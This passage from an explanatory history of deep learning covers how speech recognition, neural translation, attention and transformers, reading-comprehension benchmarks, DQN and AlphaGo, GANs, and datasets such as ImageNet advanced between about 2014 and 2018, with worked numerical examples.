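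The Switchboard test has about 21,400 words, so Microsoft's lead of 0.1 percentage points over its transcribers in 2016 amounts to about 20 words. IBM's transcribers listened to the recordings more times and did better, especially on CallHome, so whether machines had caught up depended on how carefully the people transcribed. The machines' error rate fell from 16.1% to 5.1% whichever human result is used for comparison.

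Part of this fall came from recurrent networks, which are designed for sequences. A recurrent network takes in one item at a time and keeps a list of numbers, called its state, which it updates at every step:

new state = f(current item, previous state).

The state can carry information from early words to later ones, but in a simple recurrent network that information fades quickly. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from the 1990s, adds learned gates that control how much of the state to keep and how much to replace.

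Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, tested enough versions of their system to show roughly where its accuracy came from. One residual network, a design Microsoft had developed for photographs a year earlier, had an error rate of 10.0% after training on 300 hours of speech, with a conventional language model based on counts of short word sequences. Training on 2,000 hours lowered the rate to 8.6%. Adding LSTM language models lowered it to 6.6%, and combining many networks brought it to 5.8%. The first deep network had also used about 300 hours, so most of the earlier drop from 16.1% to 10.0% probably came from better networks and training methods rather than more recordings.

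### Translation by phrases and by networks

Until about 2015, the leading translation programs were phrase-based. They collected pairs of matching phrases from millions of human-translated sentences and estimated how often each pairing occurred. To translate a new sentence, a program divided it into phrases, looked up candidate translations for each, and searched for the combination and order with the best total score. A separate language model checked whether the result was fluent. Engineers built and adjusted these parts individually.

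Researchers usually measure translation with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the output matches a professional translation. It is the geometric mean of four fractions: the shares of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the reference. Output that is too short loses points. Suppose the reference is "the man read the book" and the program produces "the man read the old book". The fractions are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3, so the score is

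100 × (5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3)^(1/4) ≈ 54.

A good translation can score badly if its words differ from those of the reference translation. Eckersley and Nasser noted that only human judgement can settle whether a translation is accurate, but human ratings are expensive and hard to reproduce.

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, replaced the entire phrase-based program with two LSTMs. The encoder goes through the English sentence word by word, and its final state, a list of 8,000 numbers, represents the whole sentence. The decoder starts from this list and produces one French word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, based on the list and the words already produced. A translation's probability is the product of its words' probabilities. Three words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, for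 example, give 0.36. The decoder stops when the most likely next item is an end-of-sentence marker, so the two sentences can differ in length.

The network had 384 million weights and trained for about ten days on eight GPUs, using 12 million pairs of sentences. One network alone scored 30.6. Five together scored 34.8, which beat the 33.3 of a phrase-based program trained on the same collection but not the 37.0 of the best phrase-based system in the 2014 contest. Feeding in the English words in reverse order had raised the single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6, probably because it brought the first English words close to the first French ones.

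### Attention

When a translation network stores every sentence in a list of numbers of the same length, a fifty-word sentence gets no more space than a five-word one. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio suspected that this was a bottleneck, and in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) they kept a separate list for each source word instead. Two recurrent networks produce these lists, one reading the sentence forwards and the other backwards, so each list describes a word together with the words around it.

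Before the decoder produces a word, a small network compares the decoder's state with each source word's list and gives it a score e. The system turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of word j = exp(e_j) / (sum of exp(e_k) over all source words k).

It then multiplies each list by its weight and adds up the results. The sum is the context for the next word. Bahdanau and colleagues called this mechanism attention.

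For example, "the man" is "l'homme" in French. If the scores at the first step are 1.0 for "the" and 0.5 for "man", their exponentials are 2.72 and 1.65, so the weights are 0.62 and 0.38. If the list for "the" is (1, 0) and the list for "man" is (0, 1), the context is (0.62, 0.38). French has several words for "the", and the right one depends on the noun. More than a third of the context comes from "man", so the decoder can use the noun to produce "l'". At the second step the scores might be 0 and 3, which puts 95% of the weight on "man", and the decoder produces "homme".

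These numbers are invented, but the real system also spread its weights over both words in this phrase. It handled changes in word order too. When translating "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it put most weight first on "Area", then on "Economic", then on "European". Nobody had marked which words belonged together. The weights vary smoothly with the scores, so backpropagation can train the scoring network along with the rest of the system.

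Bahdanau and colleagues trained a basic encoder-decoder and one with attention on the same data. The basic network scored 17.8 and the one with attention scored 26.8, which is good evidence that attention caused the gain. The basic network got much worse on long sentences, while the one with attention showed no decline even at 50 words or more. In one case, the basic network correctly translated the beginning of a definition of a doctor's right to admit patients, but changed "based on his status as a health care worker" into "based on his state of health".

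Rare words remained a weakness. The network had a vocabulary of only the 30,000 most common words in each language and replaced any other word with a placeholder. A longer-trained version scored 28.5 on all sentences, against 33.3 for the phrase-based program Moses. It scored slightly higher than Moses, 36.2 against 35.6, when the sentences contained only words in its vocabulary.

### Google's system of 2016

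In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Yonghui Wu and colleagues at Google handled rare words by splitting them into shorter pieces. Their network had eight LSTM layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder, with attention between the two and residual connections like those in the 152-layer image network. People fluent in both languages saw translations of the same sentence side by side and rated each from 0 to 6. The test used 500 sentences per language pair from Wikipedia and news sites.

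From English to Spanish, raters gave Google's phrase-based program an average of 4.89, the new network 5.43 and human translators 5.50, so the network closed almost 90% of the gap between the old program and the translators. From Chinese to English the ratings were 3.69, 4.26 and 4.64, and the network closed about 60% of the gap. Google summarised the ratings as an average reduction in translation errors of 60%, but the raters had judged overall quality, not counted errors. They also saw each sentence on its own, so they could not detect mistakes that depend on the rest of a document. Still, the test compared the network with a program that Google had refined for years, and it did not rely on BLEU.

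Networks of this size were slow to run. Dean (2022), in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, credits Google's first custom chip for neural networks with large improvements in the company's speech recognition and translation.

### The transformer

In June 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*. Their network, the transformer, has no recurrent layers. Earlier systems used attention to connect the translation with the source sentence. The transformer also uses it within each sentence, so that every word's list of numbers becomes a weighted mixture of information from all the words around it. For example, in "she put the bank statement in the drawer", the list for "bank" can take in information from "statement", which makes clear that the word refers to a financial institution and not a riverbank.

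For every word, each layer calculates three new lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To score one word against another, the layer multiplies each number in the first word's query by the matching number in the second word's key, adds the products and divides the sum by √d, where d is the length of these lists. The division stops long lists from producing extreme scores. A query of (1, 2) and a key of (2, 1) give (1 × 2 + 2 × 1) / √2 ≈ 2.8. The layer turns the scores into weights as before and uses them to mix the values. It does this with several sets of queries, keys and values at once, so one word can draw on others for different reasons. Attention alone takes no account of word order, so the researchers added numbers for each word's position to its input.

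The transformer's main advantage was faster training. A recurrent network needs 30 steps in a row to process 30 words, because each state depends on the one before. A transformer layer can process all 30 words at once, and GPUs are good at such parallel work. The number of word pairs the layer compares grows with the square of the length, from 900 for 30 words to 3,600 for 60, but this matters little for ordinary sentences.

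The transformer scored 28.4 when translating from English to German, more than two points above the best earlier result. The table gives scores for English to French on the contest's 2014 test sentences, along with Vaswani and colleagues' estimates of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| System | BLEU | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based program | 33.3 | – |
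| Best 2014 contest entry | 37.0 | – |
| Five LSTM encoder-decoders, 2014 | 34.8 | – |
| Google's system, one network, 2016 | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Google's system, several networks, 2016 | 41.2 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, one network, 2017 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The transformer's lead of 0.6 BLEU points over the combined Google networks means little, because the way BLEU is calculated can change a score by more than that. Sutskever and colleagues found that the best 2014 entry scored either 35.8 or 37.0 depending on the details of the calculation. The difference in computation is much clearer. Training one transformer took about a sixth of the operations needed for one Google network and about a fiftieth of those needed for the combination. It took three and a half days on eight GPUs. Some of the improvement since 2014 also came from more data, because the later systems trained on 36 million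 sentence pairs, three times as many as Sutskever's team had used.

### Answering questions about a text

A program can transcribe or translate a sentence well without being able to answer a question about it. In *Historic Achievement*, Microsoft's announcement of its 2016 speech result, the head of the speech group called understanding the next frontier.

The most popular test of reading comprehension was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, which Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues released in 2016. Paid online workers wrote more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. The answer to each question is a run of words in the paragraph, so a system only has to find where the answer begins and ends.

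SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the share of answers that are identical to one that a person gave, ignoring punctuation and words such as "the". F1 gives credit for overlap. Suppose the correct answer is "Denver Broncos" and the system selects "2015 Denver Broncos". Two of its three words are right (a precision of 2/3), and it has found both words of the correct answer (a recall of 1). F1 is

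2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8,

while exact match is zero.

The creators' own system, a simple classifier with hand-designed features, had an F1 of 51%. Neural networks soon overtook it. Most of them used attention to compare the words of the question with those of the paragraph, then gave every word a probability of being the first or last in the answer. In January 2018 systems from Microsoft and Alibaba passed the human score:

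| | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human score | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Microsoft | 82.7% | 88.5% |
| Alibaba | 82.4% | 88.6% |

The systems beat the human score only on exact match, by less than half a point, and were still well behind on F1. Eckersley and Nasser had observed that the two measures usually move together. The human score came from comparing one online worker's answer with those of others. Two people often choose slightly different words for the same correct answer, so the score did not show the best that people could do.

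### Shared methods, and tasks that stayed hard

The neural systems for translation and reading were trained end to end. A single network goes from the input to the answer, and training uses the error in the answer to adjust all its weights, so engineers no longer have to build and tune separate parts. The record-setting speech systems still had some separate parts. Microsoft's 2016 system kept a pronouncing dictionary and hidden Markov models, and it used neural language models only to re-rank up to 500 candidate transcripts from a conventional recogniser. But in all three fields, learned components replaced work that people had done by hand, and the fields often used the same components. Residual connections spread from image recognition to speech and translation within about a year, and attention spread from translation to reading. This sharing helps explain why so many scores rose at nearly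 the same time.

Other language tasks showed much less progress by 2017. Eckersley and Nasser's notebook covers conversation using the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest in which chatbots try to pass for people. From 2014, its judges also rated answers to set questions as plausible, semi-plausible or implausible. But the questions changed every year, so the scores can't establish a trend. Without a stable score, researchers also had no simple target to train towards.

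The Allen Institute's Aristo did slightly worse on middle school science questions than on elementary ones. It answered 57.9% of the middle school questions correctly, or 34.3% when they included diagrams. Guessing among four options would give 25%. The notebook has only one set of results for these questions, so they show how weak the system was in 2017 but not how quickly it had improved.

One likely reason for the difference is the amount of training data. The Allen Institute's collection had 5,059 questions, compared with more than 100,000 in SQuAD and millions of translated sentences. The notebook's results for bAbI, a set of short artificial stories with reasoning questions, support this explanation. Systems had solved it with 10,000 training examples for each type of question, but not with 1,000. Exam questions also require knowledge that isn't in the question, whereas a SQuAD paragraph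 always contains the answer. In 2019 the Allen Institute reported that Aristo, by then using transformers trained on large amounts of ordinary text, correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on New York's eighth-grade science exam.

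## How did AI learn to win games and make realistic images?

The systems for photographs, speech and translation learned from correct answers that people had supplied. Nobody marks the right move on each screen of a video game, so a system learning to play has only the score as feedback, and a point may come from something it did many seconds earlier. Reinforcement learning is trial-and-error learning from this kind of signal, called a reward. Between 2013 and 2017, DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, combined reinforcement learning with deep networks, first on Atari video games and then on the board game Go.

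### Learning from the score

This combination had a mixed record. In the early 1990s, TD-Gammon, a program with a small neural network, learned backgammon by playing against itself and reached the level of the best human players. The same approach worked less well for chess, Go and checkers. Many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice push a program into positions it would not have chosen. Others had shown that a network's estimates could grow without limit when it learned this way, so most researchers kept to simpler linear methods.

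Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, went back to neural networks. Their deep Q-network (DQN) is a small convolutional network that takes in the last four screens of a game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs one number, Q, for each joystick action. Q estimates the total reward the program will collect if it takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. The program usually takes the action with the highest Q, but sometimes takes a random one, because otherwise it might never find a better way to play.

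At first the Q values are meaningless. After each action, the program compares its estimate with a target:

target = reward + γ × (highest Q on the next screen).

In Breakout, for example, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose the network gives "left" a Q of 2.0. The program moves left, the ball breaks a brick for a reward of 1, and the highest Q on the next screen is 3.0. If γ is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7, so the estimate was 1.7 too low. Backpropagation changes the weights to reduce the square of this gap. If one update closes a tenth of the gap, the Q for "left" rises to 2.17. This also raises the target for the previous screen, so the effect of a reward gradually spreads back to the moves that led to it.

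Training can become unstable because successive screens are nearly identical and a small change in play changes which screens the network learns from. DQN therefore stored its last million steps and trained on random samples of them, a method called experience replay. Kumaran and Hassabis reported in *From Pixels to Actions* (2015) that performance dropped severely without it. The 2015 version also used an older copy of the network to calculate the targets, so they did not shift with every update.

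The first tests covered seven games. The last column below puts DQN on a scale where random play is 0% and the human player is 100%:

(DQN score − random score) / (human score − random score).

| Game | Random play | Best earlier linear method | DQN | Human | DQN on the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
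| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

DQN did best in games that soon reward quick reactions. Mnih and colleagues attributed its poor results on the last three games to their need for long-term strategies.

In February 2015 DeepMind published results in *Nature* for 49 games. DQN used the same network design and settings for all of them. It beat earlier learning methods on 43 games, and on more than half of the 49 it scored over 75% of what a professional tester did. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind the wall and broke the bricks from there.

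The breadth of these results was new, but a network had to be trained from scratch for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a reinforcement learning textbook, notes that a network trained on one game played others badly. DQN also had about 38 days' worth of play on each game, while the human tester practised for about two hours. Some of DQN's success came from assumptions built into convolutional networks, for example that an object matters wherever it appears on the screen. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Liang, Machado and colleagues wrote simple features that encode similar assumptions, and a linear method using them was competitive with DQN.

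### The game DQN could not start

DQN scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. In an underground temple, the player must climb down ladders, cross a gap and avoid a rolling skull to reach a key, which brings the first points. A program that begins with random moves almost never gets there. If the key required one exact series of 20 actions, and the program chose each at random from 18 options, it would succeed about once in 10²⁵ attempts. The real odds are better because many routes lead to the key, but until the program finds one, it has no points to learn from.

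*Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) supports this explanation. Hosu and Rebedea started a similar network's practice from points that human players had reached, some of them close to a reward, and its scores improved substantially. The network could learn from rewards in this game once it started near enough to find them.

Scores on the other games kept rising. Miles Brundage's *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018) put the best median score across about 50 games at roughly 150% of the human level in 2016. In late 2017, DeepMind's Rainbow, which combined several improvements to DQN, reached 223%, and its Ape-X reached 434% with far more computing power. Brundage had given a 70% chance that a program would clearly beat people at Montezuma's Revenge by the end of 2017, but none did so reliably.

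### How AlphaGo chose its moves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. No computer can try every sequence of moves in either game. Chess programs look several moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a formula that people designed, but nobody could write a good enough formula for Go.

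From 2006, the best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search. They judged a position by playing many fast, partly random games from it to the end and counting the wins, and they played more of these games from the moves that looked best. This brought them to strong amateur level. DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the search and added two deep networks, which *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes in detail.

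The policy network takes a board position as input and gives each legal move a probability. It has 13 layers and first learned from 30 million positions from strong players' online games. It predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. A copy then played against older versions of itself, and each win made the moves that led to it more likely. This copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which simulated 100,000 games per move.

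The value network estimates who will win from a position. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because consecutive positions in a game are almost the same and share one outcome. Its squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the program play 30 million games against itself and trained the network on one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on the test positions.

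During a game, AlphaGo builds a tree of possible continuations. At each position in the tree it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P / (1 + N).

Here Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the probability from the policy network, N is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose c is 1. A move with Q = 0.10, P = 0.6 and nine earlier tries scores 0.10 + 0.6/10 = 0.16. Another with Q = 0.05, P = 0.3 and one earlier try scores 0.05 + 0.3/2 = 0.20, so the search tries the second move next. The policy network keeps the search away from hopeless moves, but its influence on a move's score shrinks each time the search tries that move.

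When the search reaches a new position, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast game played to the end. If the estimate is 0.4 and the fast game ends in a loss, which counts as −1, the position gets (0.4 − 1)/2 = −0.3. The program uses this number to update its rating of every move on the path to that position. After repeating the process many times, it plays the move it has tried most often. Using the average, the program won at least 95% of games against versions that used only one of the two values. The search worked better with the policy network trained only to copy human moves than with the stronger one trained by self-play. The team attributed this to people considering a variety of good moves, while the self-trained network concentrated on a single best one.

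AlphaGo, running on one machine, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A larger version, using 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 GPUs, played Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015 and won all five formal games. Fan Hui won two of five informal games, which allowed less time per move. In March 2016 an improved version beat Lee Sedol, who held 18 international titles, four games to one. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, three games to none.

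### Learning Go without human games

These versions had all learned from human games to some extent, so it was unclear how much they depended on those games. DeepMind answered this question in October 2017 with AlphaGo Zero. The program started with the rules and random weights and learned only by playing itself, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

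One network, made of residual blocks like those in Microsoft's image recogniser, gives both the move probabilities and the estimate of who will win. The tree search uses this network but doesn't play fast games to the end. The search looks ahead, so it usually picks better moves than the network alone, and the network can learn from it. After each game, training moves the network's probabilities towards the search's choices and its estimates towards the actual result. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

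Copying people had helped AlphaGo start, but AlphaGo Zero showed that superhuman play did not require it. After 36 hours of training, it was playing better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to none while running on one machine. The team also trained the same type of network on human moves. This network was better at first and remained better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught one was beating it within 24 hours.

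AlphaGo Zero also learned Go in an unusual order. It found many standard corner sequences by itself and later replaced some with new ones, but it learned ladders only late in training, even though they are a simple capturing pattern that beginners learn early.

A second version trained for 40 days, which took a lot of computing power. The table uses the Elo scale, on which a player who leads by d points is expected to win a share of games equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

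| Program | Best-known result | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 against Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 60–0 against leading professionals online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | – | 3,055 |

The 327-point gap between the last two full programs corresponds to an expected win rate of 87% for AlphaGo Zero, close to the 89% it achieved. The last row shows that the network was rated more than 2,000 points lower when it played without looking ahead. In December 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, a more general version, had also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi well enough to beat the leading programs.

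### Did AlphaGo arrive early?

Silver and colleagues wrote that people had expected a win over a Go professional to be at least a decade away. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, was one of them. But Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, found no careful survey of experts behind this claim, and others had been more optimistic. Michael Bowling, who led the team that essentially solved a simpler form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go would take five years at most. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs and predicted that they would overtake people in four years. His date was about one year too early.

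Go programs had improved unevenly. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, they gained little from faster processors from about 2000 to 2006, until Monte Carlo tree search let them use the extra speed. Progress slowed again before programmers began trying deep convolutional networks in late 2014. By January 2016 an experimental version of the program Zen had briefly reached a high amateur rank, reportedly with help from neural networks. The advance had therefore begun before DeepMind joined it.

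DeepMind also devoted more people and hardware to Go. Brundage estimated that its team had 15 to 20 people, while Facebook had one or two working on its own Go program. He argued that AlphaGo with a single GPU would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. This comparison somewhat understates AlphaGo's strength, because DeepMind allowed two seconds per move in its hardware tests but five in its tournament against other programs. Constantin (2017), in *Performance Trends in AI*, noted that exponential growth in hardware gave AlphaGo only roughly linear gains in Elo rating, so hardware could not easily have replaced better methods.

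The win over Fan Hui probably came a few years ahead of the trend for small teams using ordinary machines. The change looks less sudden over a longer period. Grace (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that programs took more than 30 years to go from human beginner level to the level of the best player.

### Poker and Dota 2

Poker players, unlike Go players, hide information from each other, so a good player must sometimes bluff, and do so unpredictably to avoid giving information away. Two programs beat professionals at two-player, no-limit Texas hold'em in the winter of 2016–17. DeepStack, mainly from the University of Alberta, looked a few steps ahead and used deep networks to estimate how much each possible hand would be worth at that point. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands against four leading specialists and finished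 about $1.8 million ahead in chips. It used no deep learning, so not all the progress in games came from neural networks. Libratus worked out a strategy for a simplified version of the game, recalculated it in more detail during each hand, and overnight filled gaps that its opponents had tried to exploit.

In August 2017 a program from OpenAI beat a professional, Danil Ishutin, in a one-on-one match of the video game Dota 2. Players cannot see the whole map, and because the game runs in real time, they make thousands of small decisions instead of a few hundred separate moves. The program learned by playing itself. But the match used only one character, while the usual game has five players on each side and more than a hundred characters to choose from. The program also received positions and other facts from the game's software instead of reading the screen. Other players soon beat it with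 tactics that had not come up in its training, such as luring away the computer-controlled soldiers.

### A second network as the judge

Games have a score, but drawing a new face does not, because countless different pictures would be acceptable. One approach is to train a network to match example photographs pixel by pixel, but this tends to produce blurry images. If the edge of a cheek could equally well fall on either of two pixels, the safest guess is an intermediate shade for both.

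In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at the University of Montreal proposed training a second network to do the scoring. In their generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image. A discriminator D receives either a real photograph x or a generated image, and gives the probability that it is real. The two networks pull the following quantity in opposite directions:

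min over G, max over D: average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z))).

The first average is over real photographs and the second is over generated images. The discriminator is trained to make the sum large by giving real photographs a probability near 1 and generated images a probability near 0. The generator is trained to make the sum small by producing images that the discriminator classifies as real.

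Suppose the discriminator gives a real photograph 0.9 and a generated one 0.2. The sum is log 0.9 + log 0.8 = −0.33. If the generator improves until its image gets 0.6, the sum falls to log 0.9 + log 0.4 = −1.02. In theory, training ends when generated images follow the same pattern as real ones, so the discriminator can do no better than answer 0.5 every time. The sum is then 2 × log 0.5 = −1.39. Backpropagation runs through the discriminator into the generator, so the generator learns which pixel changes would make an image more convincing. A blurred cheek is easy to identify as fake, so the generator can no longer do well by producing blurry images.

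In practice the two networks are hard to keep in balance. Early in training, the discriminator rejects fakes so confidently that the second term is almost flat, and the generator learns very little from it. Goodfellow's team avoided this by training the generator to increase log D(G(z)) instead. The generator can also end up producing only a few images that fool the discriminator, a failure called mode collapse.

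### From blurred faces to sharp ones

The 2018 misuse report illustrated the progress of GANs with a row of synthetic faces from 2014 to 2017. Goodfellow's faces were grey and indistinct, at 48 by 48 pixels. In 2015 Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala used batch normalisation, the method that had sped up image recognition, and put convolutional layers in both networks. Training became more stable, and their system produced recognisable colour faces of 64 by 64 pixels.

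Larger pictures were harder to generate, because fine detail gives the discriminator more ways to tell real images from fakes. Tero Karras and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia solved much of this problem in 2017. They began with pictures of only 4 by 4 pixels, enough to show roughly where the face and background are. When both networks could handle that size, the team added layers for 8 by 8 pixels, and kept doubling the size until they reached 1,024 by 1,024. Each new layer was faded in so that it did not disrupt what the networks had already learned. The generator therefore learned the general shape of a face before details such as skin and hair.

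This was also two to six times faster than training at full size throughout, because many steps used small pictures. The team gave the discriminator a measure of how much the images in a batch differed from one another, to discourage mode collapse. They also prepared 30,000 high-quality photographs of celebrities and trained on eight powerful GPUs for four days. The final faces had 455 times as many pixels as Goodfellow's, and many could pass for photographs at first glance.

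The improvement is easy to see but hard to measure, because GANs had no equivalent of the ImageNet error rate and automatic scores agreed only loosely with human judgement. Portraits were also easier to generate, because the team had lined up the eyes and mouth in each training photograph. The same method gave less convincing results for scenes such as bedrooms, where objects can be almost anywhere.

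### Why robots improved less

Games suited reinforcement learning because a computer can simulate them perfectly. A program can play millions of games without damaging any equipment, and the rules determine who won each one. GANs had a similar advantage because the discriminator could score as many new images as the generator produced.

Robots have to practise in real time. In 2016 Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google used between 6 and 14 robot arms for about two months to collect 800,000 attempts at picking up objects. The arms got better at grasping, but AlphaGo Zero played about 120 times as many games per day as these arms attempted grasps, and each game contained a long series of moves. Robots also wear out, and somebody may have to put the objects back after each attempt. To reward a robot for folding a towel, researchers must also find a way to measure how well it did, whereas a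 game already has a score.

The results were therefore modest. At the 2015 finals of a DARPA competition for disaster-response robots, several of the losing robots fell over, and the winner took almost 45 minutes, with help from human operators, to drive a vehicle, open a door, turn a valve, climb some stairs and do a few similar tasks.

Simulation can replace some of this practice, but simulators get friction and contact slightly wrong, and a program may learn to exploit the errors. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, randomly varied the colours, lighting and camera angles in a simulator so that the real world would look like one more variation. A network trained only on these simulated images could locate real objects on a table to within about 1.5 centimetres. The network only located the objects, and a conventional planning program controlled the arm that picked them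 up.

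## What did datasets, free software and company money add?

By 2016 anyone working on image recognition could download more than a million labelled photographs and free programs for training a network on them, whereas robots had to collect their training examples slowly, one attempt at a time. Technology companies paid for much of the research and hired many of the people who did it. The 2018 misuse report lists data, software and investment among the causes of the gains, but they did not all matter at the same time.

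### How Fei-Fei Li's group built ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li started work on ImageNet in 2007, as a new professor at Princeton. She had already built Caltech 101, a collection of about 9,000 images, and checked them herself over a few months. Programs did better with larger and more varied collections, so she wanted one that covered nearly every kind of object people come across. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, she had in mind the vision scientist Irving Biederman's estimate that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of object.

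Her group took its list of categories from WordNet, a database in which Princeton researchers had sorted English words by meaning. Each entry covers one meaning, so a river bank and a savings bank have separate entries. The entries form a tree, in which a husky is a kind of working dog and a working dog is a kind of dog.

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) collected candidate pictures for each *ImageNet* category from several image search engines. An engine returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so they also searched for variations, such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" for "whippet", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave them more than 10,000 candidates per category, but only about one search result in ten showed what they had searched for.

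People had to remove the rest. Li first planned to hire students, but she and Jia Deng, a doctoral student, calculated that the job would take more than 18 years. Then she heard of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small tasks for small payments. Workers there saw a definition of the category and a set of pictures, and marked the ones that matched.

Workers make mistakes and disagree, so several voted on each picture, and the number of votes needed depended on the category. Two yes votes with none against meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. To find such probabilities, the group had at least ten people vote on a sample of pictures from each category. They then collected votes on every other picture until it passed a set level of confidence. Independent checkers later reviewed 80 categories and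 found that 99.7% of the pictures matched their labels.

The first version of ImageNet, in 2009, had 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories. By August 2014 it had grown to 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories, and the ImageNet contest used 1,000 of those categories.

Many colleagues thought the project was a mistake, and a mentor told Li, "You've taken this idea way too far." Most researchers expected progress to come from better algorithms, and some asked why anyone would collect thousands of categories when programs couldn't reliably recognise one. The leading computer vision conference gave the 2009 paper a poster instead of a talk. The first two contests seemed to support the doubters, since the 2011 winner only slightly improved on the 2010 one, and Li began to wonder whether they were right. They were partly right about the programs of the time, since Sánchez and Perronnin's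 small models had gained very little from extra photographs.

### What more data is worth

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how much a deep network gains from a larger dataset. The team, at the Chinese search company Baidu, trained networks on bigger and bigger portions of the same data and looked for the best size of network for each portion. This took about 50 years of GPU time in total. The error followed a power law:

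error = a × m^b.

Here m is the number of training examples, a depends on the task and the design of the network, and b is a negative number that sets how quickly the error falls.

For first guesses on ImageNet, b was −0.309. Suppose a network gets 60% of photographs wrong. With ten times as many training photographs, its error would be

60% × 10^(−0.309) = 60% × 0.49 ≈ 29%.

Another tenfold increase in data would bring the error rate to about 14%. Each tenfold increase halves the error rate, so the gain in percentage points shrinks each time, even as the data costs more to collect.

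The team found the same kind of curve in all four fields they tested, but with very different slopes. The last two columns below follow from the formula.

| Task | Measure | b | Left after ten times the data | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Wrong first guesses | −0.309 | 49% | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Translation | Wrong words or word pieces | −0.128 | 74% | about 220 times |
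| Predicting the next word | Cross-entropy (high if the network gave the real next word a low probability) | −0.066 | 86% | about 39,000 times |

The largest numbers are projections far beyond anything the team tried. The curve would flatten at some point, because more data cannot remove some errors, such as those from wrong labels.

The law also failed for small datasets. With fewer than about 25 photographs per category, the networks did little better than chance. Older collections such as Caltech 101 were about that small, which may help explain why researchers who relied on them saw little promise in deep networks.

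Better designs lowered a but left b about the same, so a design that removes a fifth of the errors does so whether the dataset is large or small. On ImageNet, doubling the number of photographs removes about the same share.

In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, however, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) pointed out that GPU power and network size had grown for five years while the largest training set in computer vision had stayed at about a million images. They worked with Google, which had 300 million pictures from its image search. An algorithm had sorted these into 18,291 categories using signals from web pages and users, and about a fifth of its labels were wrong. It confused tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses, for example.

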